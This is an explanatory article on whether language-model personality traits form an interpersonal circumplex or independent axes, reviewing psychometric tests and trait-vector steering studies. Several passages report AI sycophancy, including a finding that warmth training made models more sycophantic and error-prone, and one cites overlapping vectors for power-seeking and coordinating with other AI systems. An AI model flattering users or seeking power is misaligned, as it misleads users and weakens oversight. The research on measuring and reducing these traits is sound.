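# Are the character traits of language models arranged in a circle or along independent axes?

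## What a circle of traits claims, and how it differs from independent axes

The interpersonal circle is a model in personality psychology of how people behave toward one another. It arranges traits such as friendliness, arrogance and shyness around a circle according to how much warmth and dominance each involves. Traits close together on the circle tend to occur in the same people, while traits on opposite sides tend not to. Psychologists have used the circle in personality tests and psychotherapy research since the 1950s.

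The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT also have something like a character. One model may be friendly and deferential and another brisk, and the same model can play a different role if a user asks. Developers want to measure and adjust this character, and they mostly treat each trait separately, with one score or control for warmth, another for humour and another for sycophancy. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Treating traits separately makes sense if they vary independently, but if they lie on a circle, changing one also changes most of the others, by amounts that follow from the angles between them.

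### Leary's circle and Wiggins's octants

Hubert Coffey, Mervin Freedman, Timothy Leary and Abel Ossorio developed the circle in California in 1948 and 1949, and Leary (1957) set out the full system in *Interpersonal Diagnosis of Personality*. Their team recorded people talking in discussion and therapy groups, and three judges described in ordinary words what each person was doing to the others. The team used verbs such as "insult" and "help" for actions, and adjectives for how people described themselves. They gathered several hundred such terms, then merged the rare and overlapping ones until sixteen themes remained. These all seemed to concern either power or affiliation, so the researchers drew a vertical axis from submission to dominance and a horizontal one from hostility to affection. They read the other themes as mixtures, with nurturing behaviour combining strength and affection,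 and distrust combining weakness and hostility.

The circle began as a way to classify traits, and every step of making it involved human judgement. Leary expected later systems to add dimensions and admitted that the sixteen themes were not quite evenly spaced, but he held that tests had supported their order around the circle.

For scoring, Leary grouped the sixteen themes in pairs, which gives eight sectors of 45° each, or octants. Let N(θ) be the number of a person's acts in the octant centred on angle θ, with affection at 0° and dominance at 90°. Two sums then locate the person:

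Dominance = N(90°) − N(270°) + 0.7 × [N(45°) + N(135°) − N(225°) − N(315°)]

Affection = N(0°) − N(180°) + 0.7 × [N(45°) + N(315°) − N(135°) − N(225°)]

The 0.7 is both the sine and the cosine of 45°, so an act halfway between the axes counts for 0.7 on each. Over twenty hours of therapy, one patient in the book produced 820 acts of docile dependence (315°) and 260 acts of confident self-regard, at the opposite point (135°). Those two octants alone add 0.7 × (820 − 260) = 392 to the patient's affection score and subtract the same amount from the dominance score.

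*Evaluating the Circumplexity of Interpersonal Traits* (Gaines, Panter and colleagues, 1997) recounts that the personality psychologist Jerry Wiggins found in 1979 that Leary's octants bunched together in some places and left gaps in others. Wiggins wrote new scales that came closer to even spacing, and his octants became a standard version of the circle. Markey and Markey (2009), in *A Brief Assessment of the Interpersonal Circumplex*, later built a short questionnaire to measure these octants, in which people rate how accurately everyday phrases describe them.

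| Angle | Octant | Mixture | A phrase from Markey and Markey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | warm-agreeable | warmth | "Reassure others" |
| 45° | gregarious-extraverted | warmth and dominance | "Start conversations" |
| 90° | assured-dominant | dominance | "Do most of the talking" |
| 135° | arrogant-calculating | dominance and coldness | "Cut others to pieces" |
| 180° | cold-hearted | coldness | "Don't fall for sob stories" |
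| 225° | aloof-introverted | coldness and submissiveness | "Have little to say" |
| 270° | unassured-submissive | submissiveness | "Speak softly" |
| 315° | unassuming-ingenuous | submissiveness and warmth | "Think of others first" |

Psychologists call a set of variables a circumplex if they lie around a circle in two dimensions and the correlation between any two depends on the angle between them. If the circle is divided into eight octants, neighbouring octants should correlate positively, octants at right angles should be uncorrelated, and opposite octants should correlate negatively. In one of Markey and Markey's samples, about 250 adults in Oregon, warm-agreeable scores correlated at 0.54 with scores on the neighbouring unassuming-ingenuous octant, at 0.01 with assured-dominant scores, at right angles, and at −0.56 with cold-hearted scores, on the opposite side. Yik and Russell (2004),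 in *On the Relationship Between Circumplexes*, found that each of Wiggins's octants had correlations with the others that rose and fell as a cosine wave around the circle.

If two dimensions accounted for everything and the scales had no error, the correlation between two octants would equal the cosine of the angle between them: 0.71 at 45°, 0 at 90°, −0.71 at 135° and −1 at 180°. Real scales fall short of these values, partly because short questionnaires are noisy. Wiggins's table of ideal correlations, which Gaines and colleagues reprint, uses a straight line instead of a cosine, so its value at 45° is 0.50. The order of the correlations is a firmer part of the theory than the exact cosine values, which are an idealisation.

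### Both pictures have perpendicular axes

Writers often introduce the circle by describing only its axes. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents in negotiation research, recommends the circle partly because warmth and dominance are "independently measurable". *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) introduces it as two orthogonal dimensions that define a circular space. These descriptions are correct, but they would fit a pair of independent traits just as well, because warmth and dominance are uncorrelated in both cases. A researcher who sets an agent to high warmth and low dominance needs the circle only to work out what those settings imply for a further trait, such as arrogance or modesty.

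The alternative to a circumplex is simple structure. Statisticians summarise a questionnaire by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. An item's loading on a factor is the weight of that factor in the item. In simple structure, each item or scale loads on only one factor, so almost nothing lies between the axes. *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure* (Acton and Revelle, 2004) lists the requirements for a circumplex. Two dimensions must be enough to describe the data, and there must be variables between any two perpendicular axes, ideally evenly spaced and equally far from the centre. Every rotation of the axes must also describe the data equally well.

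How little separates the two structures is plain from the simulation code on the website of the Personality Project. The program gives each imaginary person two independent random scores, x and y, and builds every questionnaire item by one formula:

item = x cos θ + y sin θ + noise

The program makes a circumplex by spreading the angles θ evenly around the whole circle, and simple structure by using only 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. In both data sets, the axes are perpendicular and a person's score on one axis gives no information about their score on the other. The data sets differ only in whether any items lie between the axes.

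That difference determines whether the axes have any special status. In simple-structure data, rotating both axes by 45° makes the description more complicated, because an item that belonged wholly to warmth now needs 0.71 of each new axis. On an evenly filled circle, the description stays just as simple, because as many traits lie near the new axes as near the old ones. Psychologists have used more than one pair of axes. Wiggins took dominance and love as basic. The five-factor model, a widely used general description of personality, has extraversion and agreeableness, which Yik and Russell placed in the same plane, rotated clockwise by an average of 23.5°. On a true circumplex, the correlations can't show which pair is fundamental, though a theory of why people behave as they do might. If a language model's traits formed such a circle, an engineer who built controls for warmth and dominance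 would have chosen a convenient pair of directions, with no assurance that they have a special role in how the model works.

### Correlated traits without a circle

An overlap between two traits rules out independent axes for that pair, but it does not establish a circle, because traits can correlate in many dimensions without forming a ring. For example, three traits can each be at 60° to the other two, giving every pair a cosine of 0.5, if they spread out in three dimensions like the legs of a tripod, but not if they lie in a plane. If the second trait in a plane is 60° from the first, a third trait 60° from the second must either coincide with the first or be 120° away from it, where the cosine is −0.5.

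The circle is therefore a much easier hypothesis to disprove than plain correlation. Eight traits form 28 pairs. On a circle, seven angles measured from the eighth trait determine all 28 cosines, so a single badly misplaced value is evidence against the whole arrangement. In a space of many dimensions, many different sets of 28 values are possible, and a researcher has to measure each overlap because little follows from the others. *Integration of the Big Five and Circumplex Approaches to Trait Structure* (Hofstee, de Raad and Goldberg, 1992) presents an intermediate case. It pairs each factor of the five-factor model with each of the others, which makes ten circles, and describes traits as blends of two factors at a time.

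### Trait vectors and steering

Questionnaire researchers calculate the angles between traits from correlations across people. With a language model, researchers can also examine its internal processing. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers, its activation, which successive layers of the network update. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that researchers treat this list as a point in a space of very many dimensions, where certain directions correspond to features of the text or of the character the model is expressing. They measure how strongly a feature is present by dropping a perpendicular from the point to the feature's direction and seeing how far along that direction it lands.

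To find the direction for a trait, researchers compare text that expresses it with text that does not. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the usual recipe. They instruct a model to show the trait, let it answer a set of questions, and record its activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of each answer. They repeat this with an instruction against the trait. The trait vector is the difference between the two averages:

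v = (mean activation over trait-expressing answers) − (mean activation over answers without the trait)

Anything the two sets share, such as the language or the subject of the questions, largely cancels out. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) adds a filter when making its vector for altruism. A second model rates each answer's altruism from 0 to 100, and the paper keeps a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scores at least 50 and its opposite scores less.

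The recipe's weakness is that subtraction preserves every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If warm answers also flatter more than cold ones, the warmth vector will include some flattery. An overlap between two vectors may then reflect the examples more than the model. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) suspected that some of their own examples, designed to show only warmth or only sycophancy, contained both.

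Steering uses the vector to change behaviour. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activation:

new activation = old activation + α × v

A larger α means a stronger push, and a negative α pushes away from the trait. Zeng and colleagues add the vector at a chosen layer each time the model computes a token, at strengths from 0 to 2.5. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect stops when the researcher stops adding the vector.

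Researchers compare two trait vectors using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the vectors' dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Ogasawara and colleagues report 0.87 between a vector for seeking power and one for coordinating with other AI systems, which is an angle of about 30°. They report 0.03 between seeking wealth and short-sightedness, which is almost a right angle.

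Such figures make it hard to argue that every trait is strictly independent, and Beckmann and Butlin also note that the trait vectors in earlier studies are not cleanly independent. The shape of the overlaps is a separate question. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, in three models. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation. The leading dimension ran from roles resembling the ordinary helpful assistant to fantastical characters. These results look more like correlated traits in many dimensions than like one circle. But roles differ in far more than their manner toward other people, so the interpersonal traits could still form a circle on some plane within the larger space.

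Three different quantities are also easy to confuse. A correlation across people measures which traits occur together in a population. Cosine similarity compares directions inside one model. The cross-trait effect of steering is the change in one trait's measured score when someone steers another, so it depends on what the model then writes. A clear circle in one of these quantities would make a circle in the others more plausible but would not guarantee it, because a model's later layers can change how a direction affects behaviour, and the people or models that score the behaviour make errors.

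### What the circle predicts for a warm model

Suppose all three do line up, and let a model's current character be a point on the circle's plane, with warmth w and dominance d. A trait at angle θ then has the level

w cos θ + d sin θ

A unit step in direction φ adds cos φ to the warmth and sin φ to the dominance. The trait at θ therefore changes by

cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ = cos(φ − θ)

Sycophancy, for example, could be placed at 315°, because a flatterer is both friendly and deferential, though its actual position is an open question. At that angle, one unit of extra warmth raises sycophancy by cos(0° − 315°), or about 0.71, and one unit of extra dominance changes it by cos(90° − 315°), or about −0.71. Equal increases in both leave sycophancy unchanged, because together they move the model toward 45°, at a right angle to sycophancy. If the traits were independent axes, sycophancy would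 have its own axis, perpendicular to warmth and dominance, and a change in either would not affect it.

A unit step directly away from sycophancy, toward 135°, lowers warmth by 0.71 and raises dominance by 0.71. The model would flatter less, but it would also become colder and bossier.

On a perfect circle, two models with the same warmth and the same dominance would have to be equally sycophantic. If sycophancy lies only partly in the plane, they could differ. When the whole trait vector has length 1 and its component in the plane has length r, the predicted change shrinks to r cos(φ − θ). With r at 0.5, a unit of warmth would raise sycophancy by 0.35, and a developer could lower the part outside the plane without changing warmth or dominance.

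This matters to anyone who wants a warm model that does not flatter. Ogasawara and colleagues give the example of a model acting as a therapist, which should consider a patient's feelings without agreeing to everything the patient proposes. If a patient who feels low wants to cheer up with ice cream, a warm and sycophantic model encourages it, while a warm model that is not sycophantic stays kind, weighs the drawbacks and suggests something healthier. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth alone made models more sycophantic. It also raised the chance of a wrong answer by about 7 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by about 9 when the prompt included an emotional context.

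Ogasawara and colleagues tried to separate the two traits by steering. They scored each trait as the percentage of two-option questions on which the model favoured the answer that showed that trait.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after removing the overlap between the vectors | 51.5 | 42.0 to 43.0 |

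Pushing sycophancy down also lowered warmth by 35 points, as the circle predicts and independent axes do not. Pushing warmth up left sycophancy unchanged, but this is only weak evidence for independent axes. Ogasawara and colleagues point out that sycophancy was already near its ceiling, and the push raised warmth by only 4.5 points. Even after they removed the overlap, the less sycophantic model stayed well below its original warmth. Their plot of the training examples showed almost no text that was both warm and unsycophantic, so the vectors were built from few examples of that combination.

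The right fix for sycophancy depends on how the traits are arranged. If the axes are independent, the developer only needs to subtract the sycophancy vector. If the traits merely overlap in a larger space, the developer should measure the overlap and remove it, as Ogasawara and colleagues did. Only the circle implies adding dominance along with the warmth, which would make the model take charge of the conversation more often. Their warmth experiment involved no dominance vector, so the loss of warmth fits a circle and ordinary correlation equally well. Steering warmth and dominance up together, from a starting point where sycophancy can still rise, would help distinguish the two.

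## How circular structure is tested, and when a circle is an artefact

Psychologists long judged whether traits formed a circle by looking at plots of them. *Interpersonal Personality Measures Show Circumplex Structure Based on New Psychometric Criteria* (Acton and Revelle, 2002) calls this the eyeball test and reports that the developers of several leading interpersonal questionnaires had relied on it. But researchers can plot any set of traits in two dimensions, even if the traits need more, and two readers may disagree about whether the points look round. Formal tests check each requirement for a circumplex separately.

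| Requirement | What must hold | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | Two factors explain most of what the traits share | Share of variance explained |
| Traits between the axes | Some traits are true mixtures | Rotation test |
| Equal spacing | Neighbouring traits are equally far apart | Gap test, Browne's model |
| Constant radius | The two factors explain each trait equally well | Fisher test, Browne's model |
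| No preferred rotation | Turning the axes makes the description no simpler | Rotation test |

### Gaps, distances and rotations

The gap, Fisher and rotation tests all start from a factor analysis, which gives each scale a loading on each of two factors. Used as coordinates, the two loadings give the scale an angle and a distance from the centre, called its radius. The square of the radius is the share of the scale's variance that the two factors explain.

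The gap test sorts the scales by angle and computes the variance of the gaps between neighbouring scales around the circle. Eight evenly spaced octants have gaps of 45°, or 0.785 radians, so the variance is 0. In a simple structure with two scales at each end of both axes, half the gaps are 0 and half are 1.571 radians, so the variance is 0.62. If the same four clusters contained 128 scales, nearly all the gaps would be 0 and the variance would fall to 0.07. The threshold therefore has to depend on the number of scales.

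The Fisher test divides the standard deviation of the scales' distances from the centre by their mean, so a perfect circle scores 0. With eight scales, an ellipse that reaches 0.7 along one axis and 0.5 along the other scores about 0.12, just over the limit of 0.11 that Acton and Revelle used in 2002. The test can't distinguish a circle from a simple structure, because four tight clusters can also be equally far from the centre.

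The rotation test distinguishes a circle from a simple structure. It squares each scale's two loadings, takes the variance of the two squares, and adds up these variances over all the scales. It then rotates the axes and repeats the sum, which the Personality Project's code does in steps of 5° from 0° to 45°. The result is the standard deviation of the sums divided by their mean. A scale of radius 1 that lies on an axis has squared loadings of 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.5. After a rotation of 45°, both squares are 0.5 and their variance is 0. In a simple structure, all eight scales change this way, so the sum drops from 4 to 0. On a circle, four octants lie on the axes and four lie halfway between them. The rotation swaps the two groups, so the sum stays at 2.

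Squaring removes the signs of the loadings, so the rotation test treats a trait and its opposite alike. Scales at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° would pass it even though the other half of the circle is empty. The gap test should detect this, because the last gap, from 135° back to 0°, would be 225°. However, the Personality Project's code, dated 2006, leaves out that last gap, so it can also give these four scales a perfect score.

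### The order of the correlations

A different kind of test uses only the order of the correlations. If the octants lie on a circle, each pair should correlate more strongly than any pair further apart. Of the 28 pairs, eight are 45° apart, eight are 90° apart, eight are 135° apart and four are opposite. Comparing the three groups of eight with one another gives 3 × 64 = 192 predictions, and comparing each of those groups with the four opposite pairs gives 3 × 32 = 96 more, for a total of 288.

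The correspondence index is the share of predictions that hold minus the share that fail. It runs from −1 to 1, and chance gives about 0. Locke (2019), in *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture*, tested a questionnaire about how colleagues treat one another and found that 283 predictions held and 5 failed, so the index was (283 − 5)/288, or 0.97.

The randomization test assigns the eight scales to the eight positions in all 40,320 possible ways and recalculates the index each time, to find how often a random assignment fits at least as well as the expected one. Rotating or reflecting the circle doesn't change the predictions, so at least 16 assignments, including the expected one, always have the same index. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 16/40,320, or about 0.0004.

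A small p-value shows only that the predicted order fits better than a random one. In the earlier example of perfect simple structure, with the scales in their proper sequence and two to a cluster, 192 of the 288 predictions would hold and 96 would be ties. If measurement error broke the ties evenly, the index would be 0.67 even though no trait lies between the axes. The size of the index is therefore more informative than its significance, and 0.97 is much better evidence for a circle than 0.67.

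### Browne's model

The statistician Michael Browne proposed a model in 1992 that predicts the correlations themselves. It treats each scale as a mixture of a true score and error, and makes the correlation between two true scores depend only on the angle θ between them:

ρ(θ) = b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ cos 2θ + …

The weights b are never negative and add up to 1. If b₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, ρ(θ) is the plain cosine. The further terms let the curve fall more steeply or more gently. Each scale also has a number ζ, which measures how closely it follows its true score. To predict the observed correlation between two scales, the model multiplies ρ(θ) by both their ζ values. With the plain cosine, two scales 45° apart that each have ζ = 0.9 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.71, about 0.57.

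Researchers usually fit several versions of the circular model. The strictest requires the traits to be evenly spaced and equally far from the centre, and looser versions drop one or both requirements. A good fit with free spacing supports a quasi-circumplex, in which the traits keep their order around the circle but need not be evenly spaced. Eight scales give the model 36 variances and correlations to fit. In Acton and Revelle's 2002 analysis, the strictest version had 12 adjustable parameters and the loosest had 26, so the loosest could fit a much wider range of data.

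If the angles can take any value, the model can also fit a simple structure perfectly, by placing two scales at each of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Acton and Revelle note that Browne's model does not test for a preferred rotation. A reader therefore has to look at the estimated angles as well as the fit. *Evaluating Circumplex Structure*, a guide to the circumplex R package, presents data from 1,166 undergraduates in which the octants kept their expected order, but the gaps between neighbours ranged from under 20° to nearly 80°.

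Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good fit. A common measure is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is 0 for a perfect fit and grows with the misfit per degree of freedom. The guide gives the usual convention that values up to about 0.08 are adequate and values above 0.10 are poor. Locke accepts values up to 0.13 for circular models, and *Anankastia or Psychoticism*, a study of personality disorder traits, makes an exception for RMSEA because the measure seems to come out artificially high. This leniency may be statistically justified, but it means that an "acceptable" circle in this literature can fit worse than an acceptable model elsewhere.

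### Which tests work

In 2004, Acton and Revelle checked the tests on artificial data whose structure they already knew. They generated 384 samples, two for each of 192 combinations of conditions. Half the samples had a circular or elliptical structure, and half had a simple structure. The samples also varied in the number of people (150 or 600), the number of variables (64 or 128) and the size of any general factor, a component shared by all the scales. They applied ten criteria to each sample.

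Five of the ten criteria were ineffective. Two of these compare each variable's angle with an ideal position. They probably failed partly because factor analysis leaves the direction of the axes arbitrary, so even a perfect ring misses every ideal position if it is turned by 45°. Another uses each variable's distance from its nearest neighbour. In large samples, this criterion scored simple structures as more circular than circles, presumably because a variable inside a tight cluster always has a close neighbour.

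The other five criteria worked under at least some conditions. The Fisher test distinguished circles from ellipses. The gap test, the rotation test and two relatives of the rotation test (the variance and Minkowski tests) distinguished circles from simple structures. The true structure accounted for 55% of the variation in the Minkowski test's values, 23% in the rotation test's and only 3% in the gap test's. The Minkowski and rotation tests correlated at 0.99, so a study that reports one gains almost nothing by adding the other. Agreement between the gap and rotation tests does add support, because their correlation was 0.00.

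The tests' performance depended heavily on deviation scoring, in which the researcher subtracts each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. Acton and Revelle's 2002 paper reports each test's power, the proportion of true circles it recognises. At the 5% significance level, deviation scoring raised the rotation test's power from 0.31 to 1.00, but the gap test's only from 0.31 to 0.50. Failing the gap test is therefore weak evidence against a circle.

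### The general factor

Deviation scoring helps because it removes a general factor. In a questionnaire about problems with other people, for example, an unhappy person may report more problems of every kind, including opposite ones such as being too domineering and being too timid. If g is the variance of the general factor divided by the variance that comes from the circle, and the scales have no error, the correlation at angle θ becomes

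(g + cos θ) / (g + 1)

| Size of the general factor | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (g = 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Half the circle's variance (g = 0.5) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| Equal to the circle's variance (g = 1) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |

With a general factor half as large as the circle, traits at right angles are correlated, and opposite traits have only a weak negative correlation. The effect can be stronger in real questionnaires. Weide, Scheuble and Beauducel (2021), in *Bayesian and Maximum-Likelihood Modeling and Higher-Level Scores of Interpersonal Problems*, gave 822 people a questionnaire about interpersonal problems and estimated the correlation between opposite scales at 0.001, which matches the bottom row.

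All three rows still contain the circle. The correlations keep the same order, so the correspondence index stays at 1, and Browne's model absorbs the general factor into the constant b₀. But the traits now need three dimensions, and their positions on the circle no longer determine how they correlate. If steering effects matched the correlations in the middle row, steering toward warmth would lower coldness a third as much as a pure circle predicts.

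A general factor can also make a simple structure look like a circle. The rotation test and related tests use the first two factors, and a large general factor usually comes first. A scale that measures only dominance then loads on both the general factor and a dominance factor. With loadings of 0.5 and 0.4, as in some of Acton and Revelle's simulations, the scale lies 39° from the first axis and looks like a mixture of the two factors. When such data were not deviation-scored, the variance test misclassified simple structures as circles.

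Subtracting each person's mean (deviation scoring) restores the exact cosines only if the scales cover the circle evenly and the general factor affects them all equally. The subtraction also creates some opposition between scales. Eight uncorrelated scales with equal variances, for example, correlate at −1/7, or about −0.14, afterwards. It also discards each person's average level of interpersonal problems, which may be important in itself.

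### Rotation and the choice of items

Browne's model uses only the differences between angles, so adding 30° to every angle leaves all the predicted correlations unchanged. In any factor analysis, fit alone is not enough to choose among rotations. *Opportunities of measuring hierarchical models of psychopathology* compares factors to latitude and longitude, which would locate a ship just as precisely if someone rotated both. Louis Thurstone, who developed multiple factor analysis, invented simple structure as a way to choose a rotation. He rotated the factors until they lined up with clusters of variables, but an evenly filled circle has no such clusters.

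A more serious objection is that researchers may have created the circle themselves by the way they chose items. Wiggins built his scales by what he called trial and error, comparing five sets of items and keeping the one closest to a perfect circle. Locke began with 204 statements about workplace behaviour and divided the plane into sixteen sectors. He kept the statements that best represented each sector, saw that few of them were high or low in dominance, and wrote 24 more to fill the gaps. The result was nearly certain to be better spaced than the original list. *Circumplex Analysis* (Weide-Pannen, 2026) presents a method that sorts items into scales by computer and deliberately favours even spacing, so its scales cannot count as evidence that traits are evenly spaced. A researcher can just as easily produce a simple structure, in which each item falls near one axis, by dropping every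 item between warmth and dominance.

Acton and Revelle (2004) give part of a reply. Anyone can make a simple structure by measuring two unrelated things, such as hardness and brightness. A circle is harder to make because it needs variables that mix the two dimensions, as gregariousness mixes warmth and dominance. Selecting items can even out their angles, but it cannot make two dimensions enough to describe them. Suppose every mixture of warmth and dominance also involved some further quality of its own. A trait with loadings of 0.5 on both axes would lie at 45°, but its radius would be only 0.71, and half its variance would lie outside the plane however the items were selected.

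This reply is convincing about spacing, but less so when the original pool is large and varied. Locke also preferred statements that the two main dimensions explained well, which removed those lying outside the plane. The share of variance that two dimensions explain is therefore more informative when calculated on the full pool than on the selected items. Locke tested the finished questionnaire on new people, which guards against items chosen because of chance patterns in the first sample, but the discarded items were still missing.

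### When the objects are model vectors

For a language model, a table of cosine similarities between trait vectors can replace the correlations. A few dozen vectors are enough to fill the table, but they don't come from a sample of people. Measures such as RMSEA depend on sample size, so they have no clear meaning here. The uncertainty comes from the prompts and examples used to make each vector, and a researcher can estimate it by remaking all the vectors with new prompts and examples.

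The published thresholds do not apply here either, because they depend on the number of scales. With 64 or 128 scales and no deviation scoring, a gap-test value below 0.01 almost certainly indicates a circle. With eight scales, the corresponding threshold is 0.35, according to the circumplex R package guide, and the software provides no interpretation for any other number. The randomization test works with four or more traits. Twenty-four traits at intervals of 15° would yield 34,848 order predictions, but the researcher must fix the expected order before seeing the cosines.

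Some of the circle may also come from the way researchers make the vectors. If they make the warmth vector by subtracting cold answers from warm ones, and the coldness vector by subtracting the same warm answers from the cold ones, the two will have a cosine of exactly −1 in any model. Four unrelated trait vectors and their four mirror images, placed opposite each other on the expected circle, would therefore get a p-value of about 0.01 in the randomization test, because only one in 105 ways of pairing eight traits gets all the opposites right. Vectors for opposite traits need separate examples and a shared neutral baseline. Mixed traits raise a similar problem, because a vector made by asking for "warm and dominant" answers may lie between warmth and dominance merely because the prompt named both. A single word such as "gregarious" is a fairer test because it names neither.

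Trait vectors may share a common component, just as questionnaire scales share a general factor, and researchers can remove it by subtracting the average vector. This can distort the relations between traits if the traits cover only part of the circle. For example, the average of three equal-length vectors at 315°, 0° and 45° points toward warmth, at 0°, so subtracting it removes most of the warmth from all three. The vectors at 315° and 45° start out independent, with a cosine of 0, and become near-opposites, with a cosine of −0.96.

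The requirement that the traits fit in two dimensions is the hardest to meet by accident. Twenty-four unrelated vectors of equal length span 23 dimensions after their average is subtracted, and the best two dimensions account for only 2/23, or about 9%, of the variation. The points would still surround the centre on a plot of those two dimensions, and might look like a rough ring. A circular plot of model traits is therefore weak evidence of a circle unless the researcher also reports how much of the variation it leaves out.

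## Questionnaire studies of people: how well the interpersonal circle holds

Most of the evidence for the interpersonal circle comes from questionnaires in which people, usually university students, describe themselves. The traits nearly always fall in the predicted order around the circle, but they are rarely evenly spaced. Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about whether the unevenness matters. Their data are quite similar, so some of the disagreement comes from the models they fitted.

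### Wiggins's adjectives

In *A psychological taxonomy of trait-descriptive terms*, Wiggins (1979) set out to classify all the English words for personality traits, beginning with the interpersonal ones. His questionnaire has 128 adjectives, 16 for each octant of the circle, and people rate how accurately each one describes them. To choose the adjectives, he added up the differences between each candidate set's loadings and those of a perfect circle with equally reliable scales, then kept the set with the smallest total. Because he selected for circularity, later studies with his questionnaire can test whether the circle reappears in new people, but not whether interpersonal adjectives in general are evenly spread around it.

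Gaines and colleagues analysed two samples. Study 1 used published correlations from 132 people who had answered Wiggins's original questionnaire. In Study 2, 401 students answered a revised version with 64 adjectives. In Study 1, dominance correlated at −0.78 with submissiveness (its opposite on the circle), 0.05 with warmth (at a right angle to it) and 0.51 with gregariousness (its neighbour). The table groups all 28 pairs of octants by the angle between them and gives the average correlation for each group, with the range in brackets.

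| Angle between octants | Cosine | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.63) | 0.47 (0.33 to 0.63) |
| 90° | 0 | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 0.06 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| 135° | −0.71 | −0.40 (−0.50 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.43 to −0.18) |
| 180° | −1 | −0.74 (−0.78 to −0.71) | −0.67 (−0.76 to −0.64) |

The ranges do not overlap in either study, so all 288 predictions about the order of the correlations hold, and the correspondence index is 1. This agrees with an earlier study of a large dataset, in which Terence Tracey and a colleague tested only the circular order and found strong support for it. *Affect and interpersonal behaviors* (Yik, 2010) cites that result in a summary of the mixed findings on these scales.

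### The "ideal" circle that failed

Gaines and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the traits do not form an ideal circumplex. They compared three models, each with a dominance factor and a warmth factor. In the ideal model, they fixed every loading in advance. In the quasi-circumplex model, they estimated the loadings but required matching ones to be equal, and in the noncircumplex model they dropped that requirement.

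In Study 2, moving from the ideal model to the quasi-circumplex reduced χ², a measure of total misfit, from 89.44 to 42.85 with only four extra parameters. Dropping the equality requirement added another eight parameters and reduced χ² by a further 4.89, no more than would be expected by chance. In Study 1, neither step improved the fit significantly, but with 132 people the test had little power to reject any of the models.

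The eight traits in Study 1's "ideal" model form a square standing on one corner, not a circle. Gaines and colleagues took the loadings from Wiggins's straight-line table, so dominance had a loading of 1 on its own factor and each in-between trait had loadings of 0.50 on both factors. A trait at (0.50, 0.50) is only 0.71 from the centre and lies on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). These loadings also imply a correlation of −0.50 between gregariousness and aloofness, which are supposed to be opposites, but the observed correlation was −0.74. When the computer estimated the loadings, all eight traits ended up between 0.76 and 0.83 from the centre, so the "quasi-circumplex" model was much rounder than the "ideal" one.

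Reviewers of the paper had called the 0.50 loadings arbitrary, and one suggested using cosines instead. Study 2 used cosines, which made its ideal model a true circle with a radius of 1. That model predicts a correlation of −1 between opposite traits, which only scales without measurement error could reach. The scales in Study 2 had reliabilities between 0.75 and 0.90. Two scales with reliabilities of 0.80 cannot correlate below −0.80, even when the underlying traits are perfect opposites. The ideal model therefore failed largely because of measurement error in the questionnaire. In the quasi-circumplex that replaced it, the in-between traits were within 6° of their expected positions.

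The choice of model still affected a practical conclusion. Gaines and colleagues also measured how much 113 of the participants trusted their romantic partners. Warmth predicted trust under both the ideal model and the quasi-circumplex, but dominance predicted it only under the quasi-circumplex.

According to Acton and Revelle's summary, Michael Gurtman and Aaron Pincus replied in 2000 that this kind of structural equation modelling was inappropriate for the problem, and they used Browne's model instead. They found that Wiggins's original octants were equally far from the centre but unevenly spaced, and they judged the unevenness trivial for assessing people. Gaines and colleagues could hardly have found this unevenness, because all three of their models fixed dominance, submissiveness, warmth and coldness on the axes.

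Yik and Russell tested the reply on 395 Canadian students who answered the revised adjectives. Two dimensions explained 78% of the variance and the third only about 8%, with no sign of a general factor. Browne's model fitted well when the traits did not have to be evenly spaced. After allowing for error, it estimated the correlation between opposite traits at −0.85, closer to the ideal of −1 than either of Gaines and colleagues' averages. The adjectives therefore lie close to a plane, although 22% of the variance is outside it or is noise.

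### Five questionnaires compared

Acton and Revelle applied the same tests to five questionnaires in seven samples. The questionnaires were the two versions of Wiggins's adjectives, the Interpersonal Checklist from Leary's research group, and questionnaires about interpersonal problems and goals. Six of the samples were students, and the seventh was 763 adults at a Chicago convention for widowed and divorced people.

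| Questionnaire | People | Gap test (limit 0.14) | Rotation test (limit 0.19) | RMSEA, equal spacing | RMSEA, free spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal Checklist | 763 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.142 | 0.079 |
| Wiggins's adjectives | 716 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.163 | 0.111 |
| Wiggins's adjectives | 187 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.122 | 0.098 |
| Revised adjectives | 474 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| Interpersonal problems | 616 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.111 | 0.075 |
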